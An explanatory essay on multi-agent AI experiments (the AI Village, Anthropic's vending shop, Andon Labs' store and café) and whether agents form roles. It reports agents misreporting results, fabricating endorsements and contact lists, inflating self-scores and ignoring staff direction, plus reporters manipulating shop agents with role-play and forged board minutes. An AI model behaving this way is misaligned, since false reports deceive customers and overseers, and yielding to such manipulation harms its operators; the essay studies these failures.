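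Two other experiments had opposite results. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), a team of agents with roles such as planner and executor solved mathematics problems. When the researchers deleted the role descriptions, the agents mostly stopped dividing the work. Every agent gave its own final answer in at least 85 percent of first rounds, up from at most 12 percent. However, the new prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, which probably explains part of the change. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents learned to play a game called Cleanup, where apples grow only if some players spend time cleaning. Without role labels, three agents came to eat 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none and cleaned, and one barely moved. Apple counts are much firmer evidence of a division of labour than GPT-4o's reading of an agent's goals. But these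 agents learned their roles through training, whereas the models in Project Sid and the Village learn from what happens to them only through their notes.

### Lasting habits in the Village

The Village's agents run on different models, which may be enough to make them behave differently. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compared group chats among different models with chats among copies of one model, scoring each agent on behaviours such as leading and agreeing. The average similarity between agents' profiles was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 among the copies, where 1 means identical. Agents working alone showed almost none of these behaviours, so the differences depended on the group as well as the model. Using the models' real names raised the similarity in mixed groups to 0.77. Agents in the Village go by their model names, so this result suggests smaller differences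 there.

Observers of the Village nevertheless noticed strong and lasting differences between agents during 2025. OpenAI's o3 spent weeks on its spreadsheets, including a "master spreadsheet" of 856 rows, according to Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*. GPT-5 started its first goal by making a spreadsheet, and later it also neglected goals to work on spreadsheets.

Claude agents worked steadily on their goals but overstated the results. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 tests in a benchmark exercise when it had done only a fraction of them. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong without having matched a single piece. In the autumn of 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most containing false claims about who was using their products. The agents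 had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived.

Google's Gemini agents tended to assume that something was working against them. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a week of debugging, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that produced a list of 26 bugs. Staff later explained that the problems were mainly the agents' own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro was more competent but still suspicious, and it responded to this explanation by asking for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. Tekofsky's more favourable view of Gemini 3 Pro may also be right, since an agent can keep working in an environment it believes is hostile.

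These habits don't divide neatly by company. GPT-5 also made up endorsements in its outreach emails, but it sent only seven. When the Claude agents promoted a puzzle game, their claims typically became inaccurate after five to ten emails, so the other models may have had fewer chances to exaggerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were truthful. But a newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a script to play an arithmetic game and then claimed to have completed thousands of games, according to a machine-written profile by AI Digest.

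Patterns are also easy to find when there are only a few models from each company. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky found that OpenAI models ranked first for vocabulary, cheerfulness and formality, but noted that six of the twelve models were OpenAI's. If all twelve had been equally likely to rank first on each measure, an OpenAI model would still have ranked first on all three 12.5 percent of the time. The case for shared habits has a similar problem, because observers picked out the habits after watching the agents and had many to choose from.

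Some habits may come from an agent's notes instead of its model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes recorded dozens of supposed interface errors, so each new misclick looked like another one. A correction from staff added only one line to the contrary. For o3, some evidence points against this explanation. When staff gave agents blank memory files and asked them to make personal websites, o3 invented a person to put on its site. It had also invented an account name and password after starting from a blank file. Its habit of making up missing details therefore didn't depend on months of notes, though its spreadsheet habit might have.

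### Are these habits roles?

Most of these habits aren't roles, although they last and make the agents different from one another. If o3 had been the group's record-keeper, it would probably have made spreadsheets mainly when the group needed records. But Tekofsky found that it also spent its time on operations and bug logs during goals that tested each agent individually, such as playing games, when its competitors had little use for a record-keeper. Other habits, such as overstating results or blaming the computer for a misclick, aren't kinds of work.

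Agents can settle into roles without being told to, though not always useful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro became the Village's bug expert, and other agents took its reports seriously. o3 repeatedly put itself in charge. During preparations for the park event, viewers asked for a vote on its leadership, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the votes and found nine of 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position. o3's role depended on other agents going along with it, which they usually do. In AI Digest's figures for 2026, other agents agreed to 96 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's requests, and it agreed to 97 percent of theirs. But few agents regularly direct the rest. On a scale that runs from being directed to directing others, an agent called Fine-Tuned Leader scores 3.7 delegations per hour, while every other agent listed scores between −0.5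 and 0.4.

Village agents take on complementary work, but usually by agreeing to it. AI Digest reports that after a week of personality tests in 2025, the agents planned a joint story and assigned chapters according to each agent's "personality strengths". The four-month writing partnership between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 is a much better example of role specialization than o3's spreadsheets, but it's less clear that the partnership arose spontaneously, because staff had given each agent its own goal.

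One way to tell a role from a habit is to remove the agent and see whether another takes over its work. In El Kandoussi's mixed groups, one model was set up to return an error message every time. Across 21 runs, the other agents took over its tasks twice and explicitly redistributed them three times. Eight more times, they only remarked that it was missing. So agents sometimes take over missing work, but not reliably. AI Digest eventually removed o3 from the Village, and the logs from the following weeks could show whether another agent took over its spreadsheets, although the answer would be harder to interpret because GPT-5 also tended to use spreadsheets. A cleaner test would be to remove all the farmers from Project Sid after ten minutes and check whether some of the miners start to farm.

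## Does giving a shop's agent a manager and a colleague help?

In Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's office, the designers gave each agent its job, so the shop can show whether a division of work helps once it exists. The colleague, an agent that made merchandise, probably helped. It is less clear whether the manager did. Discounts fell sharply after it was added, but it approved most of the favours the shop's agent wanted to do for customers, and Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of it. Nobody tested either addition on its own, because Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs made many other changes in the same months.

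### One agent alone

In the first phase, in the spring of 2025, a single agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop from a small fridge with some baskets on top. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes some of the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

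Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

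The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after realizing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded an imaginary meeting in which security explained that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

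A second agent might have caught some of these mistakes, but only if it wasn't prone to making them too. In its report on this phase, Anthropic already worried that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons.

### The manager and the merchandise agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got a manager and a colleague. The manager, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, had a tool for setting Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the agents, where they also discussed strategy. Under Seymour's rules, Claudius needed approval for every financial decision and could not set prices below a 50 percent margin.

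The colleague, Clothius, made custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. It had its own tools for placing images on objects and ordering the finished products, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. All three agents worked for the same shop's profit, so the arrangement tested coordination rather than cooperation.

Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs with Axel Backlund, explains in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality* why they gave Claudius a manager. Claudius didn't prioritize the shop's finances. When customers asked for something free, it agreed, as a helpful assistant would. The founders therefore prompted a second agent to put profit first and monitor Claudius.

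Seymour wrote like a chief executive. In one message it congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, more than double the target, and told it to "Build the empire." The same message gave a quarterly target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. The error was small, but checking figures was part of the manager's job.

### What changed under the manager

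After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

The manager may have had an effect even though it approved 89 percent of requests, because an agent that needs permission may stop making its weakest ones. The fall in discounts fits this explanation. Whether the shop gained overall depends on how much each kind of concession cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. As Anthropic points out, a discount only reduces what the shop earns on a sale, while a refund or a credit gives up the whole amount. If a shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10, cutting the discounts by 80 percent would save $160, but tripling the refunds would cost another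 $400.

The figures are also counts, not rates, and the shop was expanding to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. If sales tripled over the same period, three times as many refunds would mean that the refund rate hadn't changed, and the fall in discounts would be even larger relative to sales. Some of the refunds may also have been for orders that never arrived, in which case the shop owed the money. So the figures show that the shop gave fewer discounts and more refunds, but not whether it was less generous overall.

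### Why did the manager agree so often?

Backlund told Latent Space that in the agents' discussions, Seymour usually began as a tough manager who tracked margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour would allow an exception. After some back and forth, the two agents would end up agreeing.

Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour had many of Claudius's weaknesses and blind spots. For example, a product engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem. Seymour called the idea "Brilliant!" and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the customer would buy the onions elsewhere and the shop would settle any difference in price. Seymour cancelled the deal only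 after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

Petersson suspects a deeper cause. He thinks the models remain helpful assistants however firmly a prompt tells them to be capitalists. When two of them talk for hours, their context windows fill with each other's messages and they drift back towards their trained behaviour. Staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour had been talking all night. In one exchange, the two agents celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had taken the business from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline", and both declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". When Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by meaning, one group was about religion, existence and transcendence.

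Anthropic compares these conversations to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" it described when it released the Claude 4 models. According to one of Latent Space's hosts, two copies of Claude left to talk to each other in tests of those models also ended up exchanging emojis and praising silence, so the drift doesn't seem to depend on running a shop. In the shop, more forceful prompts eventually stopped it.

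Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar escalation in a deployment with two operations agents and a CEO. The report doesn't name the site, but it is very probably Anthropic's shop. The agents' messages to each other were consistently more long-winded and less professional than their messages to customers. An agent could also escalate alone. When customers wanted refunds and Andon Labs' staff didn't respond for about half an hour, the CEO wrote in capital letters in its own reasoning about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. The report warns that, in extreme cases, such perceived urgency stops agents from using their tools efficiently.

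The hierarchy was stable in that neither operations agent tried to overrule the CEO or get around its decisions in months of working together. This is less reassuring if the CEO was approving eight requests out of nine, because Claudius then seldom had a refusal to get around.

If a shared model was the problem, running the manager on a different one might still not be enough in a shop. Agents from several companies did find errors in each other's mathematics in the Village, but Andon Labs had used six models by August 2025 and found all its agents very sycophantic. GPT-5 made up a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and, when questioned, gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team when Petersson asked who made sure prices were fair. If the weakness comes from training models to please people, a manager running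 on another company's model may well share it.

A sceptical question from a person sometimes worked better. One of Andon Labs' agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had taken $40 for goods costing about $493,345. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal was generally effective, whether staff or well-meaning customers did it. Seymour was supposed to give the same reminder automatically. Perhaps it failed because Claudius could argue with it at any length, and because Seymour often knew only what Claudius told it about a customer's situation.

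### What else could explain the improvement?

Anthropic thinks required procedures were among the changes that helped most. Claudius had been answering requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. New prompts made it check both with its research tools first. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the shop could honour its quotes. A required check has an advantage over a manager because it comes before every quote, whatever hard-luck story the customer tells.

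Anthropic also considers Clothius a success, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Many of its products made a decent profit, and its most popular item was a branded stress ball. It even made money on some tungsten cubes. But much of the profit may have come from the laser engraver Andon Labs had bought for the cubes and from staff's existing demand for merchandise. Claudius might have done just as well with the same tools. Separate jobs may still have helped, because Claudius had been struggling with too many conversations at once. Backlund describes one agent jumping between ten Slack threads, each about a different order. Andon Labs dealt with this by running several copies of Claudius in parallel, each with its own conversation and some shared memory. These copies were also colleagues in a sense, though customers still seemed to be talking to one agent.

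The table lists other changes from the same period and what each could explain without any help from the manager.

| Change in phase two | What it could explain |
|---|---|
| Newer models, first Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 | Better judgement about prices and requests |
| Inventory system that always shows what an item cost | Fewer sales at a loss |
| Web browser and better supplier research | Cheaper stock and more accurate quotes |
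| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Fewer unpaid orders |
| Required checks of price and delivery time | Higher margins and fewer broken promises |
| Parallel copies of Claudius | Less confusion between orders |
| Stricter prompts | Fewer discounts |
| Customers losing interest in haggling | Fewer discounts |

Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases, so comparing the shop before and after Seymour's arrival also captures the effects of some of these other changes. Anthropic had machines in three cities and could have given a manager to only some of them, although employees in different offices might have behaved differently.

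The timing offers a little more evidence. In late August 2025, when the CEO in Andon Labs' report had been working for months, none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. By December, weeks with a negative margin had become rare, according to Anthropic. If the two reports cover the same shop, having a manager was clearly not enough to make it profitable. The switch to Sonnet 4.5 later in the phase could explain the improvement at least as well. Backlund's experience in 2026 also suggests that the model matters. He says Claudius is better at avoiding low quotes with the latest Sonnet model, so it has less need of a manager to stop it.

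One of phase two's best-known failures happened before Seymour took over, so it isn't evidence about the manager. Andon Labs had asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new CEO's name. One employee, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg", and another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organization had voted for it. Claudius then confused choosing a name with choosing a CEO and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembers that the human CEO resigned the next day. Petersson also says that, in the same vote, someone persuaded Claudius that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, and Claudius recorded 164,000 votes for it.

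### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and let reporters try to break both versions of Claudius. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in a *Journal* article that To Vima republished.

The first version of Claudius had no manager and ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but started breaking them after Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Then Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, told it that it was breaking a company rule he had made up and had to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, several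 bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to cut prices or order special items. Long then produced a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff. According to forged minutes, its board had purportedly suspended Seymour's powers of approval and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which resisted at first but accepted the board's supposed decision after talking it over with Claudius. Everything was free again.

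The second version had a better model as well as a manager, and the reporters had already practised for a week, so the trial isn't a direct comparison between a lone agent and a managed one. Stern doesn't say how many days the second version held out. It failed without Long having to deceive the manager, Seymour, directly, because Claudius believed the documents and brought them to Seymour as news. Nothing in Stern's account suggests that Seymour checked them with anyone outside the conversation, such as Andon Labs. A manager that gets its information through its worker offers little protection once someone has fooled the worker.

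Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested instead that Claudius's context window had filled up with instructions and conversations, which made it easier for it to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than the versions ordinary customers use. Either could have contributed, but a full context window doesn't explain why a second agent, with a narrower job, accepted the forgery too.

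### The shops of 2026

By mid-2026, according to Backlund, Seymour was handling new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. Backlund says the agents arrived at this new division of work themselves, which would make it another case of roles forming without assignment. It also made Seymour's role less like a manager's and more like Clothius's.

The new arrangement didn't prevent miscommunication. While the two agents were discussing a purchase, Seymour told Claudius not to buy the item because Seymour would buy it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and that they would need to talk about Claudius's job. But Claudius hadn't defied the instruction. Neither agent could see what the other was doing between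 messages, and giving one of them more authority wouldn't have changed that. Backlund thinks Andon Labs has explored such multi-agent set-ups "too little".

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs expanded the project from a vending machine to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Accounts of these businesses mostly attribute decisions to one named agent, so they offer evidence on how an agent works with human staff, but little on whether it would do better with an AI manager or colleague.

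The first, Andon Market, is a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company signed a three-year lease and let Luna do what it wanted with the space. Luna advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, and its human employees greet customers and restock the shelves. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asking "the Board" for help with broken tools or uncertain strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly when the agent has misreported its own decisions, as Luna did with the staff rota. Backlund says that Luna lost track of its scheduling tools, started keeping the rota in its own text files and left the shop closed at weekends. When someone asked why, Luna said it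 was giving the team a rest, although it had scheduled people to work.

Luna's memory also failed in a more serious matter. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder. Similar procedures had helped Claudius, but its prompts had made it carry out its checks, while Luna had to remember that its policy existed.

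The shop is not a commercial success. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a September report from the news site SFGate, whose visitor saw no customers and found that the business was losing money fast. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses, but describes the employees as content.

A café in Stockholm followed in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favorable account of its first two weeks. But Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Some of that spending was on setup, so it doesn't show how the café would do over a year. Petersson accepts that two sites can't show which models make a profit, and these two are also in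 different cities and trades.

Mona's human colleagues have been a useful check on it. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas now display its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they call the "Hall of Shame".

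## How does joint work break down?

Mona's baristas catch its mistakes because they can see the kitchen, but agents in the Village mostly see what their colleagues write, and they tend to believe it. In several of the Village's worst failures, one agent made a small mistake and the others accepted it, wrote it into their notes and built on it. In other cases the agents agreed on the facts but couldn't tell when their work was finished. Newer models check claims much more often, which has made some of these failures shorter, but they are hardly better at knowing when to stop.

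### The contact list that never existed

In June 2025, the agents were organizing their event in a San Francisco park, and OpenAI's o3 had the job of finding a venue. It had already made up a budget and a phone. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts that o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people for no apparent reason.

o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". A file with the right name and nothing in it looks a lot like a list that someone has lost, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover it. AI Digest records that o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes, which are digital fingerprints of a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but they went on searching.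 Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village's help desk.

The agents spent four days searching for a list of sign-ups that had never existed. On 13 June, five days before the event, a staff member told them categorically that they hadn't lost any sign-ups. He said one of them had probably hallucinated the loss and all of them had then recorded it. The agents eventually accepted this. At two hours a day, the search took eight hours, a sixth of the time they spent on the project.

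By the end of the search, each agent could point to evidence for the list, including a file, some hashes, its own notes and three colleagues who were also looking. All of this evidence went back to o3's original claim, so four agents agreeing was no stronger evidence than one agent's word. Kozobarich describes a similar problem in an experiment where agents correctly rejected a scam. Two of them relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have faked, but treated their agreement as a second check.

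Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement for spreading the belief, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agents ignored plenty of other things their colleagues told them. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed everyone an image for the story, and nobody used it. AI Village says it is still exploring why some information enters the group's memory and some doesn't. The agents may have been more likely to accept the list because it came with an instruction and seemed to offer 93 guests when they badly needed some.

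Newer models can still talk each other into a shared misperception. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer known as floomf2653 reconstructs one case from the Village's recordings. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to repay a loan on Manifold, a prediction market that uses a currency called mana. On the morning of 6 August, it was considering selling its holdings at a loss to meet the next day's deadline. Just before 2 p.m., someone broke into its account and sent most of its mana away. Other users then urged it to send what it had left to its creditor. GLM-5.2, whose own goal was the agents' wellbeing, warned the chat of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its notes from ignoring spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". By noon the next day, it was refusing to repay the loan even if someone gave it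 the full amount.

The group's account of a pressure campaign also led another agent to disown a message it had sent. Claude Opus 4.5 had relayed a request that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the creditor. Opus 4.5 reread the message the next morning and, because the request contradicted the group's account, concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this as another case of the pattern it had been tracking.

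floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's warning helped turn Opus 4.6 against repaying. The order of events fits, but the break-in was real and some of the messages were hostile, so Opus 4.6 might have become suspicious without any warning. The case against GLM-5.2 is stronger on the supposed impersonation, since Opus 4.5's own earlier activity would have shown that it had sent the message.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

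Kozobarich argues that when agents shorten their notes, they keep conclusions and lose doubts. Within a session, an agent that suspects a mistake can check its log of actions. After rewriting its notes several times, it may have only the claim that it checked a document thoroughly. Tekofsky suspects that this is how o3 came to believe its own inventions. When o3 shortened its notes, it probably dropped the fact that a made-up detail was only a placeholder.

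The Village's most inflated claim seems at first to be a case of this. In October 2025, the Claude agents were emailing charities about their benefits screener. Two representatives of the charity Heifer International wrote back, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. (The machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) seems to have missed both replies.)

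Opus 4.1 understood Heifer's refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that because the refusal was polite, Heifer must have read and reviewed the screener. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the screener, and that this was "social proof". It then wrote in emails that Heifer found the screener valuable. In later emails, it wrote that a senior director had tested the screener and that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded, though o3 had run the loading test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener. Even Opus 4.1 eventually told charities that Heifer was "deploying globally". According to Kozobarich, the most extreme claim was that Heifer's teams were using the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries, and that it cut their manual screening time by 90 percent.

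The agents' notes listed the supposed validation as something to mention in all future outreach, which made it easy to repeat. But when Tekofsky checked Opus 4.1's notes, they contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim and the refusal, so missing information can't explain why Opus kept writing the false version. The Claude agents' emails about their puzzle game also became false, although no colleague had misled them. Trying to persuade strangers seems to have contributed to the false claims at least as much as the loss of doubts from the notes.

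### Did the agents mean to deceive?

In November 2025, Tekofsky reported that nobody had yet seen a Village agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. AI Digest then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did. Some gave fake web addresses, and others reported actions they had never taken.

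The review's 64 cases amount to about one in every 1,700 summaries, but this rate understates how often Village agents make things up. Many of the summaries must cover routine steps, such as clicking a button, where there is little to fabricate. The review also counted only fabrications that the agent had announced in its reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers for the puzzle game, it wrote in its reasoning only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". Most of the roughly 300 emails that the Claude agents tried to send over two weeks that autumn contained false claims, far more than the 64 cases in the whole review, and Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive behind them.

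The summaries may not match the reasoning, either. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that the summaries for Google's Gemini agents had become more relaxed in tone, and that some began with a statement that the user wanted them to be Gemini. They suspect that a smaller model was writing the summaries. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro called two of its rivals "smug bastards" while it congratulated them in the chat. If a second model writes the summaries, it could leave out an intention stated in the reasoning or add one that wasn't there.

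A better way to find false reports is to compare what agents say with what they did. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes such a study, which Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, began when it joined the Village in September 2026. It searched 17 months of logs for cases where an agent claimed to have done something but its command record contradicted the claim. Fable 5.1 and another agent, Kimi K3, rated ten batches of claims without seeing each other's ratings. Their agreement was fairly high (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they found no contradicted claims. This is encouraging, although the profile omits how many claims there were and which models made them. The method also can't catch a false claim about what a charity thinks.

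Agents were still misreporting their own results. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V3.2, a Village agent that was trying to build relationships with software developers. On 17 September, it raised its own score for the quality of these relationships from 35 to 98.2 out of 100 in under four hours, although no outsider had replied to it in that time. It had given itself credit for seven comments that other accounts had written days earlier, and it later cut the score to about 30. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site, so its account needs some caution. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also a 2025 model, and newer models may behave differently.

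Memory seems to be the newest agents' weak point. AI Digest finds that Fable 5.1's errors come mostly from misremembering, and that it fixes them by going back to the original text. It often corrects itself in public, and has even corrected its corrections. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which research agents shared a server for their papers. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Those agents could check every result by running code. An agent can also check its memory of an email by rereading it, which the Claude agents of 2025 did not do with Heifer's replies.

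### Knowing when to stop

In August 2025, during a break between goals, the agents discussed what to do with a new tool for asking people to carry out physical tasks. Kozobarich describes five minutes of this discussion. Claude Opus 4 proposed a global artwork that satellites could see, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to a more feasible scavenger hunt. The agents then added to the hunt, calling each other's ideas "brilliant". They wanted time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, and a launch that followed the sun across 24 time zones. o3 started on a flowchart and planned a dashboard, three datasets and a backup system for email submissions.

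According to AI Digest, agents working on a project called the Global Data Mosaic lost two full days because only o3 could open the submission form. A person eventually found the right link, but agents using one version of the Firefox browser then couldn't type in the form.

The agents were planning the hunt for participants they didn't have, though each addition made sense given the one before. If people were going to visit locations, the locations needed codes, and if people sent in data, someone needed a way to view it. Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating the process than making policy.

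Agents also stop too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5, struggling with short and technically broken sessions, repeatedly promised that this time it would make progress, then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. When one agent announces that it is wrapping up, others often do the same. Kozobarich attributes both stopping too early and carrying on too long to open-ended goals, which give agents no clear sign that they have finished, so they use a substitute. An agent that goes by how much it has produced will carry on too long, and one that goes by its colleagues' sign-offs may stop too soon.

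Agents sometimes keep working on an old goal even after they get a new one. *The Best Lack All Conviction* reports that in November 2025, agents were debugging software for o3 instead of blogging, and that the software was left over from October's poverty goal. Claude Opus 4.5, which had just joined, concentrated on its blog. The difference could be because it was a newer model or because it had no notes about the old project.

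AI Digest's remedy for idleness was an automatic message reminding agents to get back to work. Sonnet 4.5 needed several. Fable 5.1's study later found that 1,574 automated chat messages had produced no lasting change. Both can be true, because a reminder can get an idle agent working again without changing its habits. By contrast, one edit to the agents' standing prompt raised their use of comments marked with a hash sign from 0 to 78 percent in three days. The standing prompt has the advantage that the agent sees it at every turn, while a chat message soon drops out of view. But writing comments is much easier than judging whether a project is finished, so a better prompt may not reduce idleness or overwork as much.

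The newest models still have this problem. Fable 5.1's goal was to write a paper on AI safety and get as many citations as possible. It published 25 versions of the paper, then counted downloads every day for five weeks, which it later admitted measured "almost nothing about citations". It then compiled a list of about 110 checked claims from other agents' reflections, and concluded that this was just another counter.

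AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* describes something similar in an agent that ran a merchandise store from July 2026. Its goal was to maximize profit, but sales were rare, so it kept expanding everything else. By autumn it had about 50 products and 80 illustrated fables, but only roughly 20 orders and $360 in profit. It had recognized in August, after a nudge from a staff member, that it was working for "craft and goodwill, not conversion". Both agents described the problem accurately once they looked for it, but neither stopped in time without prompting. Recognizing the problem also did little for Fable 5's sales.

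### Gemini 2.5 Pro's broken computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro's troubles began with misplaced clicks, which it recorded in its notes as system errors. In the merchandise competition of summer 2025, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. It became convinced it was trapped and published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Staff then fixed its computer and talked with it until it seemed better.

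Other agents started to see bugs too. AI Digest reports that in the first week of September, when the goal was to hold debates, the agents gave up debating to document supposed bugs, although a staff member repeatedly told them to get back to the debates. The agents found that they couldn't reproduce 48 percent of the bugs they had reported. The other 52 percent weren't necessarily real, because an agent can reproduce a supposed bug by repeating its own mistake.

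Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the Claude agents, usually the steadiest in the Village, gradually lose confidence in their own computers. The two Gemini agents wrote authoritative-sounding bug reports with names like "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". Some Claude agents were convinced by their colleagues that the environment was broken, and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. Kozobarich and Horwitz say their article is far from rigorous, and the Claude agents also had technical trouble of their own. Still, a belief in bugs spreads particularly easily, because any agent that clicks around a screen will soon make an error that seems to confirm it.

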